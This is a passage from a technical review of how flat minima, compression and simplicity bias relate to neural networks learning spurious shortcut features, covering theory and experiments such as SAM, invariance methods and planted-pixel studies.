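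Extra information about the factors helped. Labels for the two correlated factors on only 100 images were enough to reduce the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often separated the factors perfectly, even when they were strongly correlated. These models learned without class labels, so the results don't directly show how a classifier would behave. But *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even with labels for every factor, no representation can store correlated factors in independent parts. It proposes conditional independence as the goal instead, a condition that the bird and the background meet once the label is given.

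### When compression needs several environments

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, work out when compression removes spurious features. They call core features fully informative if, given those features, the rest of the input adds nothing about the label, as with clear birds. Otherwise the core features are partially informative, as with blurry birds. They argue that core features are fully informative in most datasets labelled by people, because people look at the object and ignore its surroundings. But if the object is blurred, a person may use the background to decide on the label.

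Their simplest example of full information has the same structure as the clear birds. Any linear classifier that gives the core feature more weight than the spurious one makes no training errors, so low error alone does not determine the spurious weight. Such a classifier predicts correctly while the spurious feature stays within the values seen in training, but a new, extreme value could change its predictions. Minimizing the entropy of the representation removes the spurious feature using only one training distribution.

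Ahuja and colleagues prove a more general result for linear classifiers. When the core features are fully informative, adding an entropy penalty to ordinary training guarantees the best possible error in every new environment. This requires that the core features separate the classes with a gap and take no new values after the shift, and that the spurious features equal a linear function of the core features plus some noise. The noise requirement excludes backgrounds that always match. Ahuja and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can give this guarantee if the core features can take new values after the shift.

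Compression also speeds up learning in the simple example. Gradient descent without a penalty eventually reduces the spurious weight to a negligible share of the core weight, but slowly. For a spurious feature that is right 90% of the time, the penalty had brought the ratio of spurious to core weight down to 0.001 when the ratio under ordinary training was still at least 0.09.

When the core features are only partially informative about the label, compression can select a spurious feature instead. In another example from Ahuja and colleagues, the label depends on whether two core bits differ, with some random errors, and a single spurious bit matches the label with fewer errors. The spurious bit has an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 2 bits for the core pair, so it takes fewer bits to represent. It also predicts the label better, and nothing in a single training distribution shows that it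 is spurious.

Data from several environments can reveal which feature is spurious if the spurious correlation varies between them. Suppose the core rule is right 90% of the time everywhere, while the spurious bit is right 95% of the time in one environment and 98% in another. A classifier that uses only the core bits should predict the same probabilities in both environments, but one that uses only the spurious bit should predict different probabilities in each. Invariant risk minimization, a training method that Ahuja and colleagues build on, uses this difference. It looks for a representation on which one final classifier is optimal in all environments, which excludes the spurious bit.

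This can take many environments. For linear regression with partially informative features, the guarantee requires more than 2d sufficiently varied environments, where d is the number of inputs. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, so the guarantee for a linear model on its pixels would require more than 6,144 environments. With that many, invariance works with or without compression, but compression alone fails.

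Ahuja and colleagues tested the combinations on four image datasets. Two are versions of Colored MNIST. In one, the digit fully determines the label, and in the other, the labels are noisy, so colour adds information. The other two are Terra Incognita, which contains photographs from wildlife cameras, and COCO, which contains photographs of everyday objects. Ahuja and colleagues assumed that the core features in these two datasets are fully informative. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

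| Dataset | Core features | Ordinary training | Compression | Invariance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, labels from digits | Full | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Colored MNIST, noisy labels | Partial | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita | Full | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO | Full | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The results on Colored MNIST fit the theory well. Compression accounts for the whole improvement when the digit determines the label. When the labels are noisy, compression alone raises accuracy only to about 50%, which is chance level for two classes, while invariance raises it to 67%. Results on the two photographic datasets also favour compression, although invariance alone helped on Terra Incognita.

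These results support compressing the network's representation, which Ahuja and colleagues approximated by penalizing the representation's variance. They did not measure or change flatness. Flat minima would give the same benefit only if flatness produced this kind of compression and the core features were fully informative.

### Simple shortcuts and the amount of data

The example so far assumes that the network knows the training distribution exactly. With limited data, the complexity of each feature matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model this with the minimum description length principle, the same idea that motivated the search for flat minima. They treat a network as if it chose the rule with the shortest total description:

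total bits = bits to describe the rule + Σ −log₂ p(y|x)

The sum over the training examples is the number of bits needed to record their labels given the rule's predictions. The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the amount of data.

With clear birds, a rule based on the background is wrong 5% of the time, so encoding the labels with it takes 0.286 bits per example, or 286 bits for 1,000 examples. A rule based on the bird makes no errors and needs no bits per example, but the rule itself may take longer to describe. For 1,000 examples, it gives the shorter total only if its description is less than 286 bits longer than the background rule's. For a dataset the size of Waterbirds, that limit rises to about 1,370 bits. A simple shortcut therefore gives the shorter total only until there are enough examples to offset the core feature's longer description.

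More data can also reduce robustness. When the birds are blurry, a rule that uses only the bird needs 0.47 bits per example, and adding the background lowers this to 0.17. With enough examples, the total reduction will exceed the number of bits needed to describe the background, however complex it is. Marty and colleagues conclude that robustness can require an amount of data between a minimum and a maximum. Below the minimum the network uses a simple shortcut, and above the maximum it uses complex features that predict well in the training environments but may fail elsewhere.

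They tested this on images of handwritten digits, which the network had to classify as below 5 or at least 5. Each image had a colour whose link to the label reversed between two environments. In some experiments, each image also had a watermark, a column of black and white pixels that identified the environment. To use the watermarks, a network had to memorize which patterns belonged to which environment, so the researchers could make this feature more complex by adding patterns.

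In one experiment, 75% of the images came from one environment, so colour alone predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit predicted it every time. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on the digit when trained on more. In another experiment, the environments were balanced, 15% of the labels contradicted the digit, and each environment had 50 watermark patterns, so colour and watermark together determined the label exactly. Reliance on the digit peaked at an intermediate amount of data, beyond which the networks relied increasingly on the watermarks.

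Marty and colleagues also predicted how much data each switch would take. To estimate a rule's description length, they trained networks on growing subsets of data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples before the networks learned the feature. Across experiments that varied the features' reliability and complexity, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

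This is strong evidence that the trade-off determines which feature these networks use, but the measure of complexity makes the result somewhat less surprising. A feature counts as simple if the same kind of network learns it from few examples, so we would expect networks trained on few examples to use it. The theory is more informative about how complexity and accuracy together determine the point at which networks switch features. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and the theory assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features. In practice, the networks switched gradually and used both features for a period.

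Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complex features, because the network has already learned part of what it needs. The same dataset can then favour a shortcut in one network and the core feature in another.

### Whether ordinary training compresses the input

Even when the core features are fully informative, the argument requires training to compress the representation. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported such compression in 2017. The hidden layers' information about the input first rose, then fell during a long second phase of training. Achille and Soatto suggested that their own theory could explain this, because if SGD lowers the information in the weights, the representation should compress.

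Saxe and colleagues disputed the finding in 2018. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), they found that compression depended on the activation function, which converts each unit's summed input into its output. Functions that level off at both ends, such as tanh, produced a compression phase, while linear functions and those that level off at only one end did not. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review, also cites a result that deep linear networks can generalize without compression.

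Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) replied in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* with improved estimates of mutual information, which showed compression in networks whose activation functions do not level off. The amount of compression varied greatly with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalization. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019) gives a milder reply, reading the results of Saxe and colleagues as ruling out only a universal compression phase at the end of training.

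Later studies have not settled the matter. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh. According to *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023), a review by Geiger leans towards the view that compression does not occur, and Lorenzen and colleagues argue that it appears consistently only in the output layer. The same paper cites a study that measured information in the weights and found two phases.

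Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure information. In a noiseless network, they have to add noise or round the values to get a finite estimate. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) notes the objection that rounding produces the two phases. When tanh units approach their limits, for example, many different values round to the same number, and the estimated information falls.

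The dispute weakens the claim that ordinary training routinely compresses representations, though it doesn't refute Achille and Soatto's theorems, which concern networks with noisy weights. Even when compression occurs, it may not favour the core feature. Chelombiev and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights significantly increased compression. In Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA experiment, strengthening such a penalty lowered worst-group accuracy. We would expect this drop if compression preserved gender as a clue to hair colour, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different networks.

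## What theory says flat minima select: simple and shared features

The information-theoretic argument links flatness to the network's representation through a chain of bounds, some of them loose. Other theorists directly study which network a flatness-seeking training method produces, and most conclude that such methods favour networks with few features. None of their theorems about flatness includes a spurious feature, so any conclusion about shortcuts is an inference.

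### One linear feature in every neuron

The most complete result comes from Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*. They study a network with one hidden layer of m neurons. Neuron j computes a weighted sum of the inputs, θⱼ·x, known as its pre-activation, and applies an activation function φ to it. The network's output is the sum over all neurons:

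f(x) = φ(θ₁·x) + … + φ(θₘ·x)

The training method is label-noise SGD, which adds fresh random noise to the labels at every step. The noise keeps the weights moving among the many settings that have zero loss, where training would otherwise stop. Earlier work had shown that the weights drift towards a lower Hessian trace if the learning rate is small. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that this drift comes arbitrarily close to the lowest trace possible at zero loss, from any starting weights.

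At that lowest trace, all neurons have the same pre-activation on any given training example:

θⱼ·xᵢ = φ⁻¹(yᵢ/m)

In effect, the network has m copies of one linear feature. When all inputs have length one, the trace at zero loss is proportional to Σᵢ Σⱼ φ′(θⱼ·xᵢ)², the sum of the squared slopes of the activation function. The neurons' outputs on example i must add up to yᵢ, and splitting that total equally keeps this sum low. For example, suppose φ(z) = z³ + z and two neurons must produce a total of 4. If each has a pre-activation of 1, each outputs 2 and the squared slopes add up to 32. If one neuron produces the whole output, its pre-activation is 1.38, the other's is 0, and the sum is 45.9.

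In general, the trace is at a minimum only if φ″(θⱼ·xᵢ) has the same value for every neuron. Since φ″ is strictly increasing under the theorem's assumptions, the pre-activations must be equal too.

Those assumptions are restrictive. The first and third derivatives of φ must be positive, which excludes the most common activation function, ReLU (it outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged). The output weights are all fixed at one. The training inputs must be linearly independent, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. The convergence proof also requires another condition on φ and a small enough learning rate.

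Gatmiry and colleagues also tested a few cases the theorem doesn't cover, all with tiny artificial datasets. With six examples in five dimensions, one linear feature could not fit the data, and the network converged to two features, the fewest possible. With 15 examples in ten dimensions, the neurons formed clusters with nearly identical pre-activations.

### Fewer features under SAM

Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) had already seen something similar in practical networks. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, they measured a layer's feature rank, the number of principal components needed to capture 99% of the variance in its outputs. SAM lowered the feature rank in nearly every network they examined. In one large vision transformer, the rank three quarters of the way through the network fell from 595 to 314. The exception in that set of networks was an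 MLP-Mixer, another type of image classifier, where the rank at the same depth rose from 301 to 477.

They explain the effect in a small ReLU network. To a first approximation, SAM minimizes the loss plus ρ times the length of its gradient. That gradient is longer when more neurons are active, so each SAM update contains a component that lowers the pre-activation of every active neuron. This component is proportional to the square root of the loss, so it is strongest early in training. A neuron whose pre-activation becomes negative on all training examples outputs zero on them and stops contributing to the network's output.

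In a test of this mechanism, a network with 100 neurons learned to match the outputs of one with three. SAM reduced the larger network's feature rank from 19 to 4, and with the largest ρ, only ten of its 100 neurons were active on any training example.

Having fewer features did not by itself improve accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues forced the final layers to have low rank without using SAM on a task that matches photographs to captions. One retrieval error fell from 23.3% to 22.7%, while the other rose from 22.2% to 22.9%. SAM reduced the same errors by 4.7 and 3.0 percentage points. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore regard low rank as a side effect of SAM. SAM lowers rank by removing activations that the network does not need to fit the training data, but this does not determine which feature remains when a core and a spurious feature both fit the data.

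### When the flattest networks memorize

A flat minimum need not use shared features. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) show this with a simple task in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. An input is a list of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. This is the XOR problem, in which neither bit alone predicts the label. Wen and colleagues measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and train with SAM on one example at a time, a version that earlier theory links to a low trace.

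| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Does SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant added to a neuron's pre-activation. It makes such a difference because it lets a neuron respond to a single training example and output zero for every other input. A network with one such neuron per example fits the training set but outputs zero on all new inputs.

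Wen and colleagues prove that this memorizing network is as flat as any network can be. When a network fits its data under squared error, the trace is

(2/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. For labels of ±1, each squared length is at least 2√(d + 1) in a network with bias. The memorizing network reaches this limit on every example, but so does a network with four active neurons that computes the correct rule. With 30 bits, both have a trace of about 22.3, so the trace gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

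In experiments with 30 bits and 100 training examples, SAM on the network with bias found a flatter minimum than gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, but generalized much worse. With layer normalization, which rescales each example's activations to a fixed length, networks that memorize the training data are again among the flattest. SAM still generalized almost perfectly in this case, so something other than a low trace must have led it to the correct rule.

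With batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activations across the training set, the flattest solutions come closest to the hoped-for behaviour by putting almost all their input weight on the two relevant bits. In an experiment, the weights for these two bits had norms of about 42.5, compared with at most 5.65 for any other bit. However, the theorem behind this result requires every pattern of irrelevant bits in the training set to appear with all four combinations of the relevant ones. This makes the irrelevant bits exactly uncorrelated with the label, so the theorem covers nuisance features rather than spurious ones.

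### Stability and coherence

Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, argue that SGD prefers features that many examples share, and that SAM strengthens this preference. They start from linear stability, which describes whether training stays near a minimum after a small displacement. In a direction with curvature λ, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηλ. The displacement shrinks in every direction only if

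η < 2/λ_max

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. At a learning rate of 0.05, the limit on λ_max is 40. Around a minimum with an eigenvalue of 100, each step multiplies the displacement by −4, so the weights soon leave.

SGD's stability depends on the curvature of each small batch, which can differ from the average over the training set. Suppose there are 100 training examples and two minima, and the average Hessian has λ_max = 1 at both. At one minimum, every example has curvature 1 in the same direction, so SGD is stable up to a learning rate of 2. At the other, each example has curvature 100 in a direction of its own, so SGD with one example per batch becomes unstable above a learning rate of 0.02.

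Chang and Khanna measure this difference with a coherence matrix. If Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss on example i, the matrix and the coherence σ are

Sᵢⱼ = √Tr(HᵢHⱼ)

σ = λ_max(S) / maxᵢ λ_max(Hᵢ)

In the example, σ is 100 when all examples share a direction and 1 when none do. SGD with batch size b and learning rate η is certain to diverge if η ≥ (σ/λ_max)/√(n/b − 1), so for a given λ_max, SGD can remain stable at a higher learning rate when the minimum is more coherent.

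For SAM, they assume that the loss is exactly quadratic near the minimum. The gradient after SAM's uphill step is then H(I + (ρ/‖Hw‖)H)w, where w is the displacement from the minimum. They replace ‖Hw‖ with a constant α, which gives an effective Hessian

H_SAM = H(I + (ρ/α)H)

In the simplified version of SAM, which holds α constant, an eigenvalue λ becomes λ + (ρ/α)λ². With ρ/α = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 30 becomes 120, so a minimum that is stable for gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.05 is unstable for SAM. Near the minimum, ‖Hw‖ approaches zero but the uphill step keeps its length ρ, so real SAM can't settle exactly at the minimum as the simplified version can.

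To connect coherence with simplicity, Chang and Khanna return to the XOR task and networks with bias. They construct solutions that respond to combinations of C input bits, with one neuron for each of the 2^C combinations. The simplest has C = 2 and uses only the relevant bits. All fit the data and can have the same trace, but simpler solutions are more coherent because more examples share each neuron. Chang and Khanna conclude that simpler solutions are more stable under SGD and that SAM amplifies the difference.

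The conclusion doesn't follow for these networks, because coherence and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue fall by exactly the same factor as C grows. The ratio σ/λ_max in the divergence condition stays the same. Chang and Khanna's quadratic approximation lets us calculate the largest stable learning rates for 30 bits and a large training set.

| Solution | SGD, one example per batch | Gradient descent, full batch | SAM, full batch, ρ/α = 1 |
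|---|---|---|---|
| C = 2 | 0.18 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| C = 5 | 0.18 | 9.6 | 8.0 |

The two solutions are equally stable when training uses single examples, but the more complex one is more stable with full batches, and SAM increases its advantage. Chang and Khanna found that training converged faster near simpler solutions. However, higher curvature also speeds up convergence when the learning rate is well below the stability limit, so their finding doesn't show that simpler solutions tolerate higher learning rates.

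Their measurements during training are also mixed. As ρ rose from 0 to 0.1, the average number of components needed to capture 90% of the variance in the features fell from 6.2 to 5.6, which fits a preference for simplicity. But coherence also fell, from 133.9 to 65.7, whereas in theory SAM favours coherent solutions. Wen and colleagues' experiment is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because SAM failed to generalize on the same task and type of network even though a simple solution existed.

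Two other analyses reach the opposite conclusion about SAM and simplicity. *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (2024) studies a small convolutional network whose inputs contain two features, one faster to learn than the other, and concludes that SAM learns them more evenly than gradient descent. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proves that SAM also spreads learning time more evenly across features in a model built on self-attention, the mechanism behind language models. Both results concern early training, while Chang and Khanna's analysis concerns behaviour near a minimum, so all three could hold for the same network. The early effect also fits experiments in which SAM improves features that SGD neglects.

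### A shortcut that SGD learns first

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) add a spurious feature to the XOR task. The label still depends on whether the first two bits differ, but a third bit matches the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples (λ here is the share of exceptions, not an eigenvalue). They train both layers of a ReLU network with SGD, using new examples at every step.

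Their theorem covers very strong correlations, where λ shrinks towards zero as the number of bits d grows. After a number of steps proportional to log(d)/η, up to a slowly growing factor, accuracy with high probability approaches 100% on examples where the third bit matches the label and 0% on the rest. By then, the network has seen enough data that it would have learned the XOR rule if the third bit had been uninformative.

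The proof tracks the weights during training. The third bit predicts the label by itself, so its weight begins growing almost immediately. The weights for the XOR rule can grow at a similar percentage rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. Once the network classifies most examples confidently using the third bit, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

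This proof does not use the Hessian or any other measure of sharpness. The network has also not reached a minimum of the loss, because it still misclassifies the exceptions.

When λ stays constant, the exceptions keep contributing to the gradient. In simulations with a large enough share of exceptions, the network eventually learned the XOR rule, although some neurons continued to track the spurious bit. In a simplified model of a single neuron whose XOR weight starts at 0.01, that weight takes nearly five times as long to overtake the spurious weight when 1% of examples are exceptions as when 10% are.

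### What flatness would favour

The only theorem here that includes a spurious feature therefore does not involve flatness, so any link between the two has to be inferred. A background that matches the label in 95% of images is a feature nearly all examples share, and a network that relies on it can be simple and coherent. If flat minima favour simple, shared features, they should favour this shortcut unless the core feature is simpler.

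Gatmiry and colleagues' networks support this prediction. Suppose the core feature is an XOR rule and the spurious feature is a single bit. The flattest network has only one linear feature, so it cannot represent the XOR rule. It can instead use the spurious bit and fit the examples where that bit is misleading through other bits that happen to distinguish them. Even if the core feature is also a single bit, the network may still use the spurious one. If the two bits always agree in training and the weights start at zero, they get equal weight by symmetry.

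Wen and colleagues' networks lead to a different prediction. If one of the 30 input bits is spurious, we can compare three ways for a network with bias to fit the XOR labels. The traces follow from their formula.

| Solution | Trace if the spurious bit always matches | Trace if it matches 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| XOR rule | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Spurious bit, with any exceptions memorized | 22.3 | 24.5 |
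| One neuron per example | 22.3 | 22.3 |

The shortcut needs only two neurons when it always matches the label, compared with four for the XOR rule, but this does not make it flatter. It becomes sharper when there are exceptions, because each exception needs an additional neuron to correct the shortcut's output. No shortcut can be flatter than the XOR rule in these networks, because the XOR rule already has the lowest possible trace.

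Whether flatness favours the simpler feature thus depends on the architecture. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's setting, SGD learns the spurious bit first because that bit produces a larger gradient at the start of training, so a preference for flat minima isn't needed to explain why a network learns a shortcut.

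## The loss surface around shortcut solutions

Theory doesn't settle whether a shortcut solution should be flatter than one that uses the core feature, but researchers can train both kinds of network and compare them. Four studies from 2021 and 2022 made roughly this comparison and reported that the loss surface is flatter around shortcuts, or around the features that networks prefer to use. Most of the evidence is plots, and the few numerical measurements support this finding less well.

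### Training sets in which every feature works

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which several features, called cues, predict the label equally well. Suppose objects come in three colours and three shapes, and the training set contains only three of the nine combinations: red squares with label 1, blue triangles with label 2 and green ellipses with label 3. These combinations lie on the diagonal of a table of colours against shapes, so Scimeca and colleagues call this a diagonal training set. A network can classify it perfectly by colour or by shape.

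The combinations off the diagonal show which cue the network uses. If it labels a red triangle 1, it is using colour, and if it labels it 2, it is using shape. Over all nine combinations, the labels from a network that uses only colour match the colour every time and the shape 33.3% of the time, which is chance.

Scimeca and colleagues applied this design to DSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes, and UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs. They trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, each from ten sets of starting weights. On DSprites, where the cues were colour, size, shape and orientation, the predictions of all three architectures matched colour almost 100% of the time. Those of the fully connected network and the transformer matched the other cues only at the chance level of 33.3%, while ResNet20 also relied somewhat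 on size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, size became the main cue instead.

On UTKFace the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender and on gender more than age, but the differences were smaller. None of the three cues fully explained the predictions, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled cue.

### Surfaces, basins and paths

A network trained on the diagonal set nearly always learns to classify by colour, so finding a solution that uses orientation requires different data. Scimeca and colleagues trained ResNet20 on all the combinations, labelled by orientation alone, and did the same for every other cue. A network that classifies any of these full sets perfectly also classifies the diagonal set perfectly, because every cue matches the label there. The researchers then moved each network's weights along two random directions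 and plotted the loss on the diagonal images.

On DSprites, the surface was flatter and wider around the colour solution than around the orientation solution. On UTKFace, it was only slightly flatter around the ethnicity solution than around the age solution. Scimeca and colleagues estimated the average curvature, which is proportional to the Hessian trace, from 100 random steps around each solution. On DSprites, the loss again rose fastest around orientation. On UTKFace, it rose fastest around gender, although the networks preferred gender to age, so the curvature estimate, the only numerical measure of flatness, did not consistently match the order of preference.

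Another experiment tested how easily networks move away from each solution during further training. The researchers shifted a solution's weights by a random step, trained the network for 50 more passes through the data and checked whether it still used the same cue. Colour solutions survived large steps, while networks that started near the other solutions drifted towards colour. The table ranks the DSprites cues by preference and by the size of the step their solutions survived. Its last column gives the number of weights in the smallest network that could learn the cue.

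| Cue | Preference | Step survived | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Size | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | More than 273,000 |

Scimeca and colleagues also joined pairs of solutions by a curve along which the loss on the diagonal set stays near zero, and somewhere on it the network has to switch cues. On the curve between a colour solution and an orientation solution, the network kept using colour until close to the orientation end. They took this as a sign that colour solutions are more abundant. A single curve is weak evidence of this, since it crosses a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions and its route depends on the two endpoints.

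### The argument from abundance

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference for colour to the number of solutions that use it. If such solutions fill most of the low-loss region, training is likely to end in one of them.

Flatness matters here because flat valleys are larger. In the earlier two-weight example, the region where the loss stays below 0.01 is an ellipse whose area is 0.063 divided by the square root of the product of the two curvatures. The area is 0.199 for minimum A, 0.0063 for B and 0.0010 for C. B's region is six times as large as C's, even though B is steeper in its steepest direction. How much of the weight space a solution occupies therefore depends on the product of all its curvatures, and ranking two solutions by the largest eigenvalue or the trace can give the opposite order.

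To explain why colour solutions would be abundant, Scimeca and colleagues turn to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. They rely on a result by Valle-Perez, Camargo and Louis from 2019, which limits the probability that randomly chosen weights produce a function f:

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the function's complexity, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. With a = 1, adding ten bits to a function's description lowers the limit by a factor of about 1,000. Nobody can compute K(f) exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues instead used the number of weights in the smallest version of ResNet20 that learned a cue with less than 1% training error. These numbers, shown in the last column of the table, follow the order of preference exactly.

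The formula gives only an upper limit, so it implies that complex functions are rare among random weights but does not guarantee that any particular simple function is common. The result also depends on how one draws the weights. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that untrained networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activation functions compute more complex functions when a larger constant multiplies the input to each activation. Training doesn't draw weights at random, so a function's abundance among random weights can explain why training finds it only if gradient descent tends to reach large regions more often than small ones.

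Later work supports parts of the argument. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) analyses 10,000 features in a larger network, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Simple features dominated early in training, and complex ones tended to matter less, but the paper does not measure the loss surface. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) estimates the volume around minima for subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding mislabelled images equal to about 3% of the training set led to noticeably smaller minima, which could explain why ordinary training rarely finds them. But memorizing wrong labels makes a network more complex, while a shortcut is usually simpler than the core feature, so the same reasoning predicts that shortcuts fill a large volume.

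### Shortcuts in question answering

In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) ran similar experiments on BERT and RoBERTa, language models that they trained to answer questions about a passage. In the SQuAD and NaturalQuestions datasets, the model marks the answer in the passage. It can take a shortcut by looking in the first sentence (position), by finding the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question (word matching), or by picking the only name, date or similar item of the right type (type matching). In the RACE and ReClor datasets, the model chooses among four options, and it can look for a word that tends to appear in correct options (word cue) or for the option that shares the most words with the passage and question (overlap).

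When every shortcut worked on every training question, the models preferred position in the first two datasets and the word cue in the other two. To compare the loss surfaces, Shinoda and colleagues trained separate models on questions where only one shortcut worked, then plotted the loss on questions where all of them worked. The preferred shortcuts tended to lie in flatter regions with lower loss at the centre.

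The difference in depth suggests that the comparison is flawed. The word-matching model was trained on questions whose answers never appear in the first sentence, but the plotted loss is measured on questions whose answers always appear there. The model's weights may therefore not be at a minimum of the plotted loss, in which case the plot does not show the sharpness of a minimum.

Shinoda and colleagues also estimated each shortcut's description length, the total number of bits needed to encode the answers. The table gives these totals in kilobits. Marty and colleagues later used much the same method.

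| Dataset | Shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| | Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions | Position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| | Type matching | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Word cue | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| | Overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| ReClor | Word cue | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| | Overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

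The totals grow with the number of questions, so only values from the same dataset are comparable. The preferred shortcut has the shortest description in every case except RoBERTa on SQuAD, where word matching has the shortest. The relative gap is largest on RACE, where overlap takes at least eight times as many bits as the word cue. Guessing among four options takes 2 bits per question, or 6 kilobits for the 3,000 RACE questions, and the word cue reduces this by more than 90%. Guessing on the 300 ReClor questions would take 0.6 kilobits, so overlap hardly helped.

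A flat region did not make a shortcut hard to remove. On SQuAD, once 70% of the training questions broke the position shortcut, BERT scored equally well whether or not the answer was in the first sentence. For the word-matching and type-matching shortcuts, a gap in scores remained at almost every proportion of shortcut-breaking training questions, but this may be because the questions those shortcuts solve are easier.

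### Planted patches and pixels

The other two studies planted a shortcut in the training images and compared the result with ordinary training. In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) trained a network to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones after adding a small white patch to one corner of every even digit. They plotted the loss along the straight line from the starting weights to the final weights. Near the final weights, the loss was "surprisingly flat" when the network was trained with the patch and valley-shaped when it was trained without it. The plot covers only one direction, and Adnan and colleagues leave the curvature of the minimum to future work.

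Their main result concerns compression, which they studied by using a theory of infinitely wide networks to estimate an upper bound on the representation's information about the input. With the patch present, the bound rose and then fell sharply, and from that point the network's loss on clean test images increased. The more reliable the patch was, the lower the bound ended. In this case a representation with less information about the input was less robust, as one would expect when the shortcut is the simplest feature that fits the data.

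In *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues changed a single pixel in each CIFAR-10 training image. For each class, they chose a position and colour that stood out from the original images and used them for every image in that class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified 15.56% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.01% after ordinary training. The loss surface was much flatter with the planted pixels, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this flatness makes the minimum harder to escape.

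A network trained on the clean images already classified 99.52% of the altered training images correctly, so a solution that uses the objects fits the altered data almost perfectly. Even so, when Wu and colleagues continued training such a network on the altered images, it switched to using the pixels. This is stronger evidence of a preference for the shortcut than the plots are, but it doesn't show that flatness causes the preference.

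Both studies compare an easy training set with a harder one, because the planted patch or pixel makes the task much easier. An equally simple core feature might flatten the surface just as much. A better test would use the same altered images to measure the loss around two networks, one that uses the shortcut and one that uses the objects.

### Limits of the comparisons

Plots of the loss along random directions can miss most of the sharpness. Suppose a network with 270,000 weights has a curvature of 100 in one direction and zero in all others. The worst step of length ρ raises the loss by 50ρ², but a random step of the same length raises it on average by 1/270,000 as much. The minimum would look almost perfectly flat in a random plot, even though it is sharp by SAM's measure.

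The size of the weights also affects the plot. The same step changes a network with small weights proportionally more, and rescaling the weights can change the plot without changing the network's outputs. Scimeca et al. and Shinoda et al. used a plotting method from Li et al. (2018) that can correct for this by scaling each direction to the weights, but neither group reports applying the correction.

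The networks also learned from different data, so their loss surfaces may reflect how well each one fitted its labels. In Scimeca and colleagues' complexity test, no network learned orientation with less than 1% error, including the largest, which was about the size of a standard ResNet20. So the narrow valley around the orientation solution may partly reflect an incomplete fit.

In all the surface plots, the shortcut matched the label perfectly. When the shortcut is less reliable, a network also has to memorize the exceptions, and in the calculation for the XOR task, this memorization made the solution sharper.

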